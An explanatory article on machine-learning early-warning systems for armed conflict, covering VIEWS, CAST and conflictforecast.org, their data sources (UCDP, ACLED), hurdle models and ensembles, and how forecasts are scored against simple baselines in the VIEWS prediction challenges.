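# Machine-learning forecasts of armed conflict and why warnings often do not lead to action

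## What is a conflict early warning system, and who uses it?

A conflict early warning system regularly estimates where violence is likely to start or worsen and passes the estimates to people who could act on them. Governments, United Nations bodies, regional organisations and aid agencies run or use such systems. Some systems rely on reports from analysts and field monitors, while others use statistical models. The newer ones mostly use machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from past conflicts and applies them to current data. All of these systems are meant to give users time for diplomacy, protecting civilians or moving supplies, which become harder once fighting begins.

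Demand for such warnings is high. Researchers counted a record 65 armed conflicts involving at least one government in 2025, according to *Agenda, Monday 15 June (Stockholm)*, Uppsala University's programme for a 2026 conference on data and peace. Eight were between states, and 13 passed the usual threshold for war.

### From data to effect

A warning has to pass through several steps before it can have any effect. Someone collects data on violence and the conditions around it. A model or an analyst uses the data to make a forecast, and someone communicates the forecast to a person with authority. That person makes a decision, and an organisation carries it out, for example by sending an envoy or releasing money. The action may or may not affect the violence or the people it threatens.

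*Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems* (Sweijs and Teer, 2022) surveyed eleven systems with British government funding and described a routine for turning warnings into action. When an indicator crosses a preset threshold, an analyst writes a short brief in a standard format. A credible person takes the brief to decision-makers, who debate it, possibly with a list of interventions to choose from. Frontline responders and local partners then carry out the plan.

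The message sent with a forecast can give a very different impression from the figure itself. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which issues a new forecast each month. For Sudan in 2026, PRIO (2025) projected about 4,300 battle deaths, well below the roughly 7,200 already recorded for 2025. An official who saw only that figure could have taken it for good news, but the message sent with it was an alarm. The projection had more than doubled in a month, and Håvard Hegre, who leads VIEWS, called it "a clear warning bell".

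The process can fail at any step between collecting data and acting on a warning. Conflict datasets often miss small or informal armed groups, as participants complained at a Berlin meeting described in the Center for Crisis Early Warning's *Symposium On Crisis Early Warning* (2025). Forecasts can be wrong, and PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), an annual report to a funder, notes that they are hard to interpret without a threshold or baseline for comparison. Decision-makers may want more certainty than anyone can offer, a widely studied problem. In some places, nobody has the means to respond quickly even when the data show that a conflict is about to erupt, as Monnier, Benett and colleagues point out in *Warning Without Response*. Early action may also aggravate a humanitarian catastrophe, which Sweijs and Teer list among its risks.

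If each of the six links (data, forecast, message, decision, action, effect) held nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 53 per cent of the time. The last link, effect, is the hardest to observe. When no conflict follows a warning, either the forecast was wrong or the response worked. The record of violence looks the same in both cases, and the term "false alarm" covers both.

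### What the forecasts count

Two data projects supply most of the counts of violence. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counts deaths in three categories. State-based conflict involves a government on at least one side. Non-state conflict is fighting between armed groups other than governments. One-sided violence is the deliberate killing of civilians by a government or an organised group. UCDP records an event only if somebody died. It lists a state-based conflict for a given year once the fighting has caused 25 battle-related deaths that year, and calls it a war at 1,000. It also releases provisional data every month, without which monthly forecasts would have little recent data to use.

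ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), which began in 2005, records individual events. It defines a battle as a violent interaction between two politically organised armed groups, and its *CAST methodology* sets no minimum number of deaths. ACLED also records protests, riots and developments such as ceasefires. UCDP's data would therefore show zero for a month of skirmishes without deaths, while ACLED's count would rise.

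Which countries look dangerous depends on which deaths are counted. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, a 2025 paper on a new forecasting model, ranks Mexico sixth by conflict-related deaths from August 2024 to July 2025, with 10,029. UCDP classes fighting between Mexican cartels as non-state conflict, and Mexico is not among the ten countries for which PRIO projected the most state-based deaths in 2026. The figure of 4,300 for Sudan is similarly limited, since it covers battles between the army and its opponents but not massacres of civilians.

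A forecast also needs a unit of place and time, such as a country-month (one country in one month) or a grid-month (one map cell, about 55 km on each side, in one month). Grid-months are more useful to an agency deciding where to put a warehouse, but they are harder to forecast accurately. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares forecasts for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in 19 cells, but only seven cells reached that level. The paper's own model, ShapeFinder, forecast eight. The VIEWS map closely resembled a blurred copy of the previous year's violence.

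People who read these forecasts look for two kinds of change, onset and escalation. Onset is the start of armed conflict in a place that had none, or none recently, and researchers have to choose how many quiet years count as "recently". Escalation is a marked rise in violence in a conflict already under way. Onset has a much lower base rate, which is how often an event happens across all comparable cases. In the year that *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* examined, 77 countries, or 40 per cent, had at least one conflict death, so a forecast of "some deaths" will often be correct. But if three of 190 countries entered a new conflict in a given year, the base rate of onset would be 1.6 per cent per country-year, or about one in 760 per country-month.

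When an event is rare, high accuracy is easy to achieve. According to the programme of the 2026 conference, early warning datasets predict atrocities with 97 per cent accuracy. If that figure is the share of all cases classified correctly, a forecaster in the example above who answered "no" for every country in every year would score higher, at 98 per cent, without ever warning anyone.

### From the State Failure Task Force to today

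Scholars and governments tried to forecast violent conflict as early as the 1970s. The first large official effort came in 1994, when the CIA's Directorate of Intelligence, at the request of senior US policymakers, commissioned a group of academics to find out what precedes state collapse. This State Failure Task Force, later renamed the Political Instability Task Force (PITF), listed revolutionary wars, ethnic wars, abrupt turns away from democracy or collapses of central authority, and genocides since 1955. It found that partial democracies with high infant mortality and little foreign trade were most at risk. By one tally, its models would have predicted over 85 per cent of the major crises of 1990–1997.

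The genocides in Rwanda and Bosnia brought money and expert groups into conflict early warning. Sweijs and Teer write that early systems had little presence in the countries they covered. Systems in the early 2000s added local monitors. From 2003, two African regional blocs, IGAD in the Horn of Africa and ECOWAS in West Africa, built systems that worked entirely from within the conflict regions and had closer ties to those who respond.

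Progress was uneven after that. Following the attacks of September 2001, Western governments moved money and attention to counter-terrorism, and the 2008 financial crisis squeezed budgets further. Two of the best-known non-governmental efforts, the Forum on Early Warning and Response and Swisspeace's FAST, had closed by 2009. *Early Warning* (Barton and von Hippel, 2008) reviewed 30 publicly available models, but the Arab uprisings still took many governments by surprise. The wars that followed in Syria and Libya revived official interest.

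The European Union launched its own system in 2014. VIEWS began in 2017 and has published monthly forecasts since June 2018. In *ViEWS*, Hegre, Allansson and colleagues (2019) set out to make the system as transparent as possible and to forecast all three of UCDP's types of violence 36 months ahead. The first version forecast the probability of violence. Work with the British Foreign Office later moved the system to forecasting numbers of deaths, according to OECD OPSI, a catalogue of innovations in government. This shows that users can influence what a system forecasts.

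The field has better tools than before but less money. In July 2025 the US State Department closed its Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations, which had used data analysis to anticipate conflicts. The organisers of a panel at the 2026 conference said the field is also under pressure from a shift in attention to wars between states, which existing models were not built to capture, and from AI agents, which are changing how analysts gather data. At the same event the UN Development Programme launched another system, INFORM Warning, which covers several kinds of hazard over the next twelve months.

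### The main systems

| System | What it forecasts | How far ahead | Public? | Main users | Running in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITF (United States) | Onset of instability: civil wars, adverse regime changes, genocides | About two years | Data yes, current forecasts no | US government | Unconfirmed |
| VIEWS (PRIO and Uppsala University) | Deaths in state-based conflict, by country worldwide and by map cell in Africa and the Middle East | 1 to 36 months | Yes, including code | British, German and Canadian governments; UN Food and Agriculture Organization | Yes |
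| CAST (ACLED) | Number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians, by province, by country and worldwide | Six four-week periods | Yes | Anyone who accepts ACLED's terms | Yes |
| conflictforecast.org | Risk of armed conflict, drawing on news text | 3 and 12 months | Yes | Anyone | Team active in June |
| Early Warning Project (US Holocaust Memorial Museum) | Onset of mass killing within a country | One to two years | Yes | Policymakers, advocacy groups | Team active in June |
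| Global Conflict Risk Index (EU) | Risk of violent conflict, by country | 1 to 4 years | In part | EU diplomatic service, Commission, delegations | Team active in June |
| PREVIEW (Germany) | Mainly conflict deaths | Not published | No | Foreign Office, interministerial group | Unclear |
| African regional systems (African Union, IGAD, ECOWAS) | Alerts and risk assessments from monitors and analysts | Mostly short-term | Mostly no | Member states and regional secretariats | Unconfirmed |

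The evidence behind the entries on current status varies in strength. PRIO reported in February 2026 that VIEWS was publishing from a rebuilt software pipeline. It also called the underlying database "extremely hard to maintain" and said that its design prevents the map-cell forecasts from going global without extensive rewriting. Staff from ACLED, ConflictForecast, the Holocaust Museum and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre appeared on the June 2026 programme, which shows that the teams are active but not that every forecast is up to date. USIP (2024), a report from the United States Institute of Peace, examined a set of existing systems for West Africa and ways to link them more closely to response.

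Germany's case is the least clear. *KI in der Krisenfrüherkennung* (Mangelsdorf 2020), a set of Foreign Office slides, describes PREVIEW as a platform that included machine-learning forecasts and served, among others, an interministerial working group on early crisis detection. The ministry's digital strategy for 2025–2029, *Bessere Außenpolitik durch digitale Unterstützung* (Auswärtiges Amt), promotes a data and AI platform called PLAIN and does not mention PREVIEW. The ministry sent a desk officer for crisis early warning to the June 2026 conference, so the work continues, whether or not it is still called PREVIEW.

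PRIO says that the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS for internal planning and to advance their own forecasting, but that it is rarely told how because of political sensitivities. When its funder asked how far its work had informed decisions about money, PRIO gave itself three out of five. The Humanitarian Data Exchange, a UN platform, recorded over 5,500 downloads of VIEWS data by more than 2,300 users in 2025, which shows interest in the data but doesn't show whether it affected decisions.

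The clearest exception is a project with the UN Food and Agriculture Organization to build the forecasts into a protocol for releasing money before a food crisis, but that mechanism had not launched when PRIO reported. The EU's early warning system assesses countries every year, and EUISS, the EU's own security think tank, calls the EU the only organisation to connect such an assessment to adjustments across so many areas of policy, from mediation to development aid.

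In *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems*, Rød, Gåsste and Hegre (2024) compared the systems' transparency, key parameters and forecasts. They found that the parameters varied considerably, but there was significant overlap in the countries forecast to be at highest risk. They concluded that data and code need to be more transparent and accessible, and proposed common standards and platforms.

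When several systems name the same country, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they may be relying on the same evidence. Countries already at war tend to top any system's list. The systems also share inputs. VIEWS uses ACLED's data as one of its predictors, and both VIEWS and CAST now use infant mortality, which was one of the task force's three factors in the 1990s.

Specialists disagree about whether warning systems should publish their forecasts. Hegre, a co-author of the review, leads VIEWS, which promotes itself on its transparency. In a presentation on how to fund its monthly updates, VIEWS argued that governments and international bodies build warning systems but cannot publish the forecasts, which leaves a gap for a public system. Sweijs and Teer recommend a closed system, arguing that malicious actors could exploit a published warning. Their worry is reasonable,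 but outsiders cannot score forecasts they never see, so most of the public evidence on how well these systems perform comes from the open ones, especially VIEWS.

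## How is a machine-learning conflict forecast made?

In May 2022 the VIEWS team used a new model, with data through March, to forecast monthly death tolls for the countries of Africa and the Middle East from April 2022 to March 2025. For Yemen, it forecast up to about 1,000 battle deaths a month for three years. *Forecasting fatalities* (2022), the technical report on the model, explains how it produces these forecasts. VIEWS has since released two newer versions, but its forecasts still follow the same general steps.

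### The target and its awkward data

For each country and each map cell, the model estimates the number of deaths from state-based conflict in each of the next 36 months. The VIEWS team moved from probabilities to counts because any single threshold loses information. A high threshold, such as 500 deaths a month, misses simmering conflicts such as Kenya's and leaves the model few cases to learn from. A low one, such as 25, gives a minor insurgency the same alert as the Syrian civil war. VIEWS still publishes probabilities alongside the counts. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, these are the probabilities of at least 25 deaths in a country-month or at least one in a grid-month.

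Death counts are hard to model statistically, mainly because most of them are zero. Between 1990 and 2020, 87.5 per cent of country-months and 99.6 per cent of grid-months had no recorded deaths. Africa and the Middle East have about 13,100 map cells, so in an average month only around 50 of them have any deaths. A model trained to minimise its average error can score well on such data by forecasting almost no deaths everywhere. The grid-level models came close to this in 2022. They put violence in roughly the right places but nearly always forecast far too few deaths.

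About 8,700 country-months had deaths. The median was 28 deaths, but a few very deadly months raised the mean to 173. In 87 of these country-months, or 1%, more than 2,500 people died. The largest figure, over 48,000 deaths in Ethiopia in June 2000, is partly an artefact. UCDP could not date the deaths in the border war with Eritrea more closely than January to June, and the VIEWS software assigned them all to June. A model trained on that figure therefore learns from an inflated monthly total.

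VIEWS reduces these differences by having its models forecast the natural logarithm of deaths plus one, so a month without deaths stays at zero and 48,000 deaths become about 10.8. The size of an error then depends on the ratio between forecast and outcome, so a forecast of 30 deaths when 80 occur is about as wrong as a forecast of 3,000 when 8,000 occur.

Taking logarithms does not reduce the number of zeros. A common remedy is to discard most of the zeros before training, so that the rare violent cases make up more of the data. At grid level, the team tried discarding between 70 and 98 per cent of them. Moderate cuts brought no real gain and the largest made the forecasts clearly worse, so the team kept all the zeros.

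### Hurdle models

A hurdle model splits the forecast into two parts. A classifier, trained on all the data, estimates the probability that a place will have any deaths in a given month. A regressor, trained only on the months that had deaths, estimates how many there would be if any occurred. The model multiplies the two numbers to get the forecast.

Suppose the classifier gives a quiet district a 2 per cent chance of any deaths, and the regressor predicts 100 deaths if there are any. The forecast is 0.02 × 100, or 2 deaths. Another district, with a steady, low-level insurgency, has a 50 per cent chance of any deaths and a predicted toll of 4 if there are any. Its forecast is also 2 deaths, though an aid agency would prepare for the two districts very differently.

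One argument for the split is that the conditions that start violence may differ from those that make it deadly, and a single formula has to fit both. Another is that recording whether a clash happened is a different task from recording how many people died in it, so the two kinds of record contain different errors. This is part of the reason *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) uses hurdle models.

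Both halves usually consist of decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country had more than five deaths last month, and gives similar cases the same forecast. A random forest averages a few hundred trees, each trained on a random sample of the data. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Tree methods suit conflict data because they can pick up combinations of conditions without anyone specifying them in advance.

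Hurdle models are not always more accurate than ordinary ones. In its 2022 tests, VIEWS gave the same conflict-history predictors to an ordinary random forest and to a hurdle version. The hurdle version's squared error was 24 per cent lower for forecasts six months ahead, but 13 per cent higher for forecasts 36 months ahead. A few other VIEWS models use four states (peace, escalation, conflict and de-escalation) instead of two. In these models, a country at peace can stay at peace or move to escalation, but it cannot move directly to conflict.

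Multiplication also discards information, as the two districts show. Mittermaier and colleagues therefore keep the two parts separate and produce 1,000 possible death tolls for each cell. The quiet district would get 980 zeros and 20 tolls of around 100, while the other would get 500 zeros and 500 small ones. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) describes a contest for forecasts that include this kind of uncertainty.

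### The predictors

In 2022 VIEWS explored 48 country-level models, each pairing a set of predictors with a learning algorithm. The smallest set has five predictors, including the number of deaths in the latest month and the size of the population. The other three show how recently the country had a month with at least five deaths from each of UCDP's three types of violence. These last three values decay as e^(−t/α), where t is the number of months since the last such month and α sets the speed of decay. With α at 12, the value is 1 in the violent month, 0.37 a year later and 0.14 after two years.

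Every other set contains these five columns and adds to them:

- The conflict-history set has 28 variables, including deaths in each of the past six months and recent violence in neighbouring countries.
- About 60 variables come mostly from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), an academic project that rates political institutions. The useful ones include checks on governments and the exclusion of social groups.
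- About 40 come mostly from the World Bank, among them refugee numbers, military spending, foreign aid and population growth.
- Another set summarises news coverage.

The grid-level models use local information, such as distance to the capital, the nearest border, and oil and diamond deposits, along with local poverty and whether the government excludes the area's ethnic groups from power. For climate, they combine a drought index with the growing season of local crops and measures of how vulnerable people are to a bad harvest. One model tracks the armed groups in and around each cell, including groups too small to meet UCDP's threshold of 25 deaths a year.

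The team also tested monthly risk ratings from a commercial firm, Political Risk Services. The ratings helped only slightly, and the team planned to remove them because the public could not check them. The collection of predictors has remained large. VIEWS offered 123 at the country level for the later contest, according to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024).

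### A model for each horizon

Nobody knows next year's values for these predictors, so a model has to link present conditions directly to later deaths. To train a forecast for 12 months ahead, a programmer pairs the conditions of January 2015 with the deaths of January 2016, the conditions of February 2015 with the deaths of February 2016, and so on. Each horizon needs its own pairs, and the current VIEWS software has a component called Stepshifter for models trained this way. Before the death-count models, Hegre et al. (2020) built separate models for the near and the more distant future.

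Forecasting further ahead leaves a model less data to learn from. Mittermaier and colleagues train a separate model for each month ahead. In their example, the data end in October 2017, so a model that forecasts 14 months ahead can learn only from conditions up to August 2016. For any later month, the number of deaths 14 months afterward is not yet known.

### Combining the models

With 48 models and 36 horizons, each country gets 1,728 separate forecasts. ViEWS combines the models' forecasts into an ensemble, in which their errors partly cancel out. In the 2022 tests, a plain average of all the models had a lower squared error than any single model at each of the five horizons for which ViEWS listed results. The advantage over the best single model was negligible one month ahead and about 8 per cent at 36 months.

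The team gives some models more weight than others and finds the weights with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates evolution. The algorithm starts with 100 random sets of weights and measures how well each would have forecast a period whose outcomes are known. It makes each new set by mixing the weights of two existing sets, with occasional random changes, and is more likely to choose sets that forecast better. The ten best sets pass unchanged into the next round. After 500 rounds, the team uses the best remaining sets.

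The team has to choose the weights using years the models were not trained on, or the search would favour models that had merely memorised the past. For the tests, it trained the models on 1990–2012 and chose the weights based on their forecasts for 2013–2016. It then retrained the models on all the data up to 2016 and forecast 2017–2020.

The forecasts still need correcting, because such models tend to give death tolls that are too low and too similar to one another. VIEWS fits a smooth curve that converts raw forecasts into corrected ones without changing the ranking of cases, which typically cuts the squared error by about 10 per cent. The team calls this step calibration, although it adjusts death tolls and not probabilities. The team also scales the forecasts for grid cells so that they roughly add up to the country forecast. The country models therefore largely determine how many deaths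 to expect, and the grid models determine where in the country to expect them. PRIO says the current forecasts still tend to err on the conservative side.

### The monthly update

Each month VIEWS adds UCDP's latest provisional counts and reruns its models. The forecasts made in January 2025, for example, used data up to December 2024 and covered January 2025 to December 2027. UCDP usually publishes its provisional data around the 20th of the month, so the "one month ahead" forecast comes out when that month is mostly over.

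New data arrive every month, but the VIEWS team retrains the models only once a year, after UCDP releases its final annual dataset. The forecasts issued with data up to August 2023 came from models whose training and calibration data ended in December 2021. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was therefore in the models' input data, but not in their training or calibration data.

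UCDP applies its 25-death threshold only to its final data. A small clash can therefore appear in the provisional data used to make a forecast but be missing from the final data VIEWS later uses to score that forecast.

According to VIEWS's *Model Directory*, VIEWS published the current version, fatalities003, in November 2025 alongside its predecessor so that users could compare them. The country forecasts cover the whole world, unlike those in the 2022 report. VIEWS has not yet restored forecasts of non-state conflict and one-sided violence, which the models covered until 2021.

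The biggest change is the rebuilt software pipeline. According to VIEWS, the pipeline checks for drift, which occurs when incoming data begin to differ from the data used to train the models. It also includes HydraNet, a neural network that processes sequences of monthly maps of violence. In 2022, simple neural networks did poorly, and the team lacked the graphics processors to test more advanced ones.

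### News topics and event counts

The forecasts on conflictforecast.org use news as their main source of fresh information, because news comes out every day while economic and political statistics often come out once a year. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) describes a collection of more than five million news items published since 1989 that name a country or its capital in the headline or opening paragraph. The paper reports that about 70 per cent of them come from one aggregator, BBC Monitor, so the forecasts depend heavily on what it covers.

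The team cannot use millions of articles directly as predictors, so it first applies latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The method produces 15 of these groups, called topics, without anyone specifying which subjects matter for war. It then describes each article as a mixture of topics, for example 60 per cent economy, 30 per cent politics and 10 per cent military. The team averages these mixtures over a country's articles to get its topic shares for the month. A forecasting model can then use changes in those shares, such as a rise in the military share from 4 to 12 per cent. To smooth out jumps, the team also counts earlier months, with a weight that falls by a fifth each month, so coverage from a year ago counts about 7 per cent as much as coverage from the current month.

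A model can pick up changes in news coverage like those in Burkina Faso in 2017. In January, civilian life and sport dominated news about the country. By April, armed conflict was the leading topic, followed by courts and abuses. In an earlier working paper, Mueller and Rauh found that several news topics go with a lower risk of war and that these become more important when a country has had no recent violence.

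The topic shares then go into a random forest, which comes in two versions. The "text" version uses only news, reacts strongly to changes in coverage and comes out in the first week of the month. The "best" version adds the history of violence, so it can't come out until UCDP's data are available. Mueller and colleagues find the "best" version more accurate on average, but they recommend also checking the "text" version for surprises in peaceful countries.

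Unlike VIEWS, which gives a figure for each month, conflictforecast.org gives one probability for the whole of the next three or twelve months. It defines armed conflict as 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants in a month, or 10 deaths in a country of 20 million and 100 in a country of 200 million. It counts all three of UCDP's types of violence but does not try to predict invasions by other states. For map cells, it trains six separate forests to avoid mixing very different places. For instance, one covers cells with no deaths in five years and quiet neighbours, and another covers cells already at war whose neighbours are also at war.

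CAST forecasts the number of events, rather than deaths or probabilities, in each of the next six four-week periods. ACLED updates the forecasts every week. The predictors come largely from ACLED's own records and include recent violence nearby, protests, peace agreements in the past six months, and whether one armed group or many carry out the attacks. CAST also uses predictors that change more slowly, such as population, infant mortality and V-Dem's data on institutions.

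CAST handles the zeros with a single gradient-boosting model and no separate classifier. This works because the model uses a Tweedie objective, a rule for measuring error that suits data with many zeros and a long tail of large values. CAST's training data begin in January 2018, while those for VIEWS begin in 1990, so CAST has far fewer outbreaks of war to learn from.

ACLED forecasts provinces, countries and the world separately, and these forecasts rarely add up. For example, a country's three provinces might have forecasts of 10, 20 and 5 events, a total of 35, while the forecast for the country is 42. A reconciliation step then makes the smallest changes needed for the provinces to add up to the country, the countries to add up to the world, and battles, explosions and attacks on civilians to add up to the total number of events.

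### Why recent violence carries most of the weight

Although these systems use many kinds of data, recent conflict history dominates their forecasts. To see what drove its 2022 forecasts, the ViEWS team fitted simpler models that tried to reproduce them from a few inputs. The number of recent state-based deaths alone explained about 91 per cent of the variation in the forecasts for six months ahead and about 87 per cent for 36 months ahead. Democracy scores and infant mortality, without conflict history, explained about 17 per cent. These percentages measure how closely the forecasts follow the inputs, not how well they match later events.

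Other tests also suggest that the forecasts depend heavily on past violence. When the team removed models one at a time from the ensemble, removing most of those that relied mainly on V-Dem or World Bank data improved its performance. HydraNet, the neural network in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), uses only past violence, yet it beat VIEWS's 2020 model on the main measure for all three types of violence. This dependence on the past explains why the VIEWS map of the Kenya–Somalia border looked like a blurred map of the previous year's deaths.

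This is partly because wars last and return. Most months with deaths follow another month with deaths, so last month's toll is a good guess at next month's. Another reason is that the alternative predictors are weak. Infant mortality and political institutions change slowly, and data on them may be late or missing. They can help to identify countries at risk, but they are little help in predicting when fighting will start. Commodity prices change quickly and are central to economists' work on the causes of war, but Mueller and colleagues report that these prices add little to forecasts of outbreaks.

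A model can also use past violence as a substitute for data on the causes of conflict. Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, tested this on communal violence in West Africa, such as clashes between farmers and herders. They trained models on 2012–2019 and forecast 2020, starting with only population density and night-time lights as predictors. Environmental and governance data both improved the forecasts, but neither made any real difference once the models included past conflict. Rerunning the same model with a different random start often changed the score more than adding a whole group of predictors did.

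Drought and bad government can still matter. If they caused earlier clashes, the record of those clashes already contains much of their effect. When Mittermaier and Gottwick broke down the full model's forecasts by predictor, both governance and environment contributed, governance more so. A predictor's weight in a forecast is therefore poor evidence of what causes war. A new predictor can also easily look valuable if it is tested against a model that lacks conflict history.

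A model that relies heavily on recent violence works as long as the near future resembles the recent past, which it did not in Yemen in 2022. A truce brokered by the UN took effect there on 2 April, and fighting fell sharply. The VIEWS team ran its model in May, a month into the truce, but the data ended on 31 March.

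## How accurate are the forecasts, and do they beat simple rules?

VIEWS did not predict the truce in Yemen, and neither would anyone who assumed that the fighting of early 2022 would continue. One miss is weak evidence about a system that issues thousands of forecasts a month, so evaluators score many forecasts together and compare the result with that of a simple rule, such as assuming that next month will look like the last one. Whether the system or the rule does better depends partly on the score they choose.

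### What the scores reward

Suppose a model assesses 1,000 country-years, and armed conflict breaks out in 10 of them. The model gives a warning for 80 per cent of the outbreaks and correctly gives none for 90 per cent of the other 990 country-years. It therefore predicts 8 outbreaks and misses 2, but it also gives 99 false alarms. Its precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, is 8 out of 107, or about 7.5 per cent.

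Warnings picked at random would be right 1 per cent of the time, so the model's precision is more than seven times better than chance. An official who acted on every warning would still respond to about twelve false alarms for each real onset. Reducing false alarms would improve precision most, because quiet cases far outnumber onsets. If the model flagged all 10 onsets instead of 8, its precision would rise only to about 9 per cent. If it correctly classified 99 per cent of the quiet cases instead of 90, its precision would rise to about 45 per cent.

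AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen onset than to a randomly chosen quiet case, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The model in the example, if it gives only yes-or-no warnings, has an AUROC of 0.85, even though only 7.5 per cent of its warnings come true. AUROC does not depend on how rare onsets are. With 100 onsets in the 1,000 country-years, the model's AUROC would still be 0.85, but 47 per cent of its warnings would come true.

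Average precision is a stricter test for rare events. Cases are ranked from highest to lowest predicted risk. At each actual onset, the share of cases up to that point that were onsets is calculated, and the score is the average of those shares. If three onsets rank first, fourth and tenth, the shares are 1, 0.5 and 0.3, and the average precision is 0.6. A random ranking scores roughly the base rate, which *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* puts at about 0.005 for state-based violence in map cells. An average precision of 0.3 is therefore about 60 times the score expected by chance.

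Mean squared error, used for forecasts of death tolls, is the average of the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes. One miss by 10,000 deaths counts as much as 10,000 misses by 100, so a few very deadly months can dominate the score. In 2022, the tree-based models of Mittermaier and colleagues scored 98,556 on map cells, while a forecast of no deaths anywhere scored 98,560. Taking logarithms first, as VIEWS does, reduces this problem. The Brier score is the same calculation for probabilities, with an event counted as 1 and a non-event as 0.

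All these scores judge a single number or a ranking. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges a whole range of possible tolls with a probability for each. Its formula is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

where y is the number of people who died, F(x) is the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer, and 1{x ≥ y} equals 0 for tolls below y and 1 from y upward. Lower is better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. For a forecast of one number with no uncertainty, the CRPS is simply the size of the miss.

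*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* includes an example with two forecasts. The first gives a 90 per cent chance of no deaths and a 10 per cent chance of 101. The second gives a 50 per cent chance of no deaths and a 50 per cent chance of 120. If nobody dies, the first scores 0.1² × 101, or about 1, and the second scores 0.5² × 120, or 30. If 101 people die, the first scores 0.9² × 101, or about 82. The second scores 0.5² × 101 for the range from 0 to 101 plus 0.5² × 19 for the range from 101 to 120, which is again 30.

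About 87 per cent of real country-months have no deaths, and with that mix the first forecast has a much better (lower) score, averaging about 11.5. If the two outcomes were equally common, the second forecast would score better, averaging 30 against about 41 for the first. A forecaster does best under CRPS by stating the true odds, and exaggerating the danger to be on the safe side makes the score worse.

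The organisers applied CRPS to actual deaths instead of their logarithms, partly to favour models that forecast deaths above zero. As a result, big wars again dominate the scores. Mittermaier's team compared the yearly CRPS of their main model with the yearly number of deaths and found a correlation of 0.99998. A bad score for 2022 therefore mostly reflects the high number of deaths that year, and only scores for the same period and places can be compared.

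### Rules that need no model

The simplest rule forecasts zero deaths everywhere in every month. Another, the no-change baseline, repeats the latest month's death count. The VIEWS organisers turn this baseline into a probability forecast by using a Poisson distribution centred on that count, so a country with 100 deaths last month gets a range of roughly 80 to 120 for every month ahead.

Conflictology uses a longer record, treating a place's monthly death tolls from the latest 12 months of data as twelve equally likely outcomes for each future month. A country with nine months without deaths and tolls of 10, 40 and 200 in the other three would get a 75 per cent chance of no deaths and a one-in-twelve chance of each of the three tolls. Meteorologists have long used historical frequencies as a benchmark in the same way. A version for map cells adds the eight neighbouring cells, which gives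 108 values instead of 12. Another rule draws from 20 years of worldwide records, so it gives every place almost the same forecast.

The organisers scored these rules on the years 2018 to 2023. The table shows the average CRPS.

| Rule | Countries | Map cells |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 56.84 | 0.45 |
| Last month's toll continues | 158.16 | 2.15 |
| Conflictology | 49.36 | 0.51 |
| Conflictology with neighbouring cells | – | 0.45 |
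| Draws from 20 years of world records | 56.17 | 0.45 |

For countries, Conflictology was the best of the rules, with a score 13 per cent lower than the forecast of universal peace. The no-change rule did badly overall, mostly because of one year. It beat the forecast of no deaths in each of the first four years, but for 2023 its average error was 679 deaths per country-month. That adds up to about 130,000 deaths a month worldwide, when only about 10,000 people a month were dying. The no-change forecasts for 2023 were based on the toll of October 2022, and the most likely source of the error is Ethiopia, where a peace agreement ended the war in Tigray at the beginning of November. Conflictology used a whole year of data and had an error of 50.

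For map cells, a forecast of no deaths anywhere in Africa and the Middle East in every month ties for first place, because almost all cells have no deaths in any given month. Any model that beats this forecast at the cell level will therefore do so by a small margin, which needs interpreting.

### The first VIEWS competition

VIEWS held its first contest in 2020 to test whether teams could predict escalation and de-escalation. They forecast changes in deaths from state-based conflict in Africa, by country and by map cell. Entries were due in September 2020 and covered October 2020 to March 2021. The teams also submitted forecasts for 2017–2019, a period whose outcomes were already known.

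Most of the models did worse than the no-change baseline on common metrics, as the organisers later acknowledged in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*. The contest was about forecasting change, and this baseline always forecasts zero. That is exactly right wherever a quiet place stays quiet, which is nearly everywhere, while a model that gives many quiet places a small risk makes a small error in each.

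The organisers also combined all the entries into an ensemble, which did significantly better than the average entry, according to PRIO's account of the contest. This is weak evidence of skill if the average entry did worse than the baseline, a rule that uses no model. The same account says that models could learn to predict changes better than the baseline did. Both can be true if only the few best models beat the baseline, or if models beat it only on some measures. The organisers had added one score for this contest that accounts for the direction of change and another that accounts for distance, since a forecast that puts an escalation in the wrong neighbouring cell is still of some use.

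Models in the contest that captured how conflicts recur and cluster did particularly well, even with few predictors. But the best individual models tended to be complex models with hundreds of parameters, which are also the hardest to explain to an official.

### The 2023/24 challenge

In the second contest, 13 teams entered 24 models that forecast probability distributions of death tolls, and the main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). According to the preprint of *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, teams had until 23 June 2024 to submit final forecasts, which used data up to April and covered each month from July 2024 to June 2025. PRIO put the forecasts on a public dashboard in July 2024.

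Fixing the forecasts in advance matters because it is easy to score well on years whose outcomes are known. The teams also forecast each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data up to the preceding October, and the organisers planned to give these years about the same weight as the real future. But the teams knew what had happened in those years, and one team chose how much of each country's history to use by picking the length that gave the best CRPS in them. This is a legitimate way to build a model for the future, but the model's scores on those years overstate how well it forecasts.

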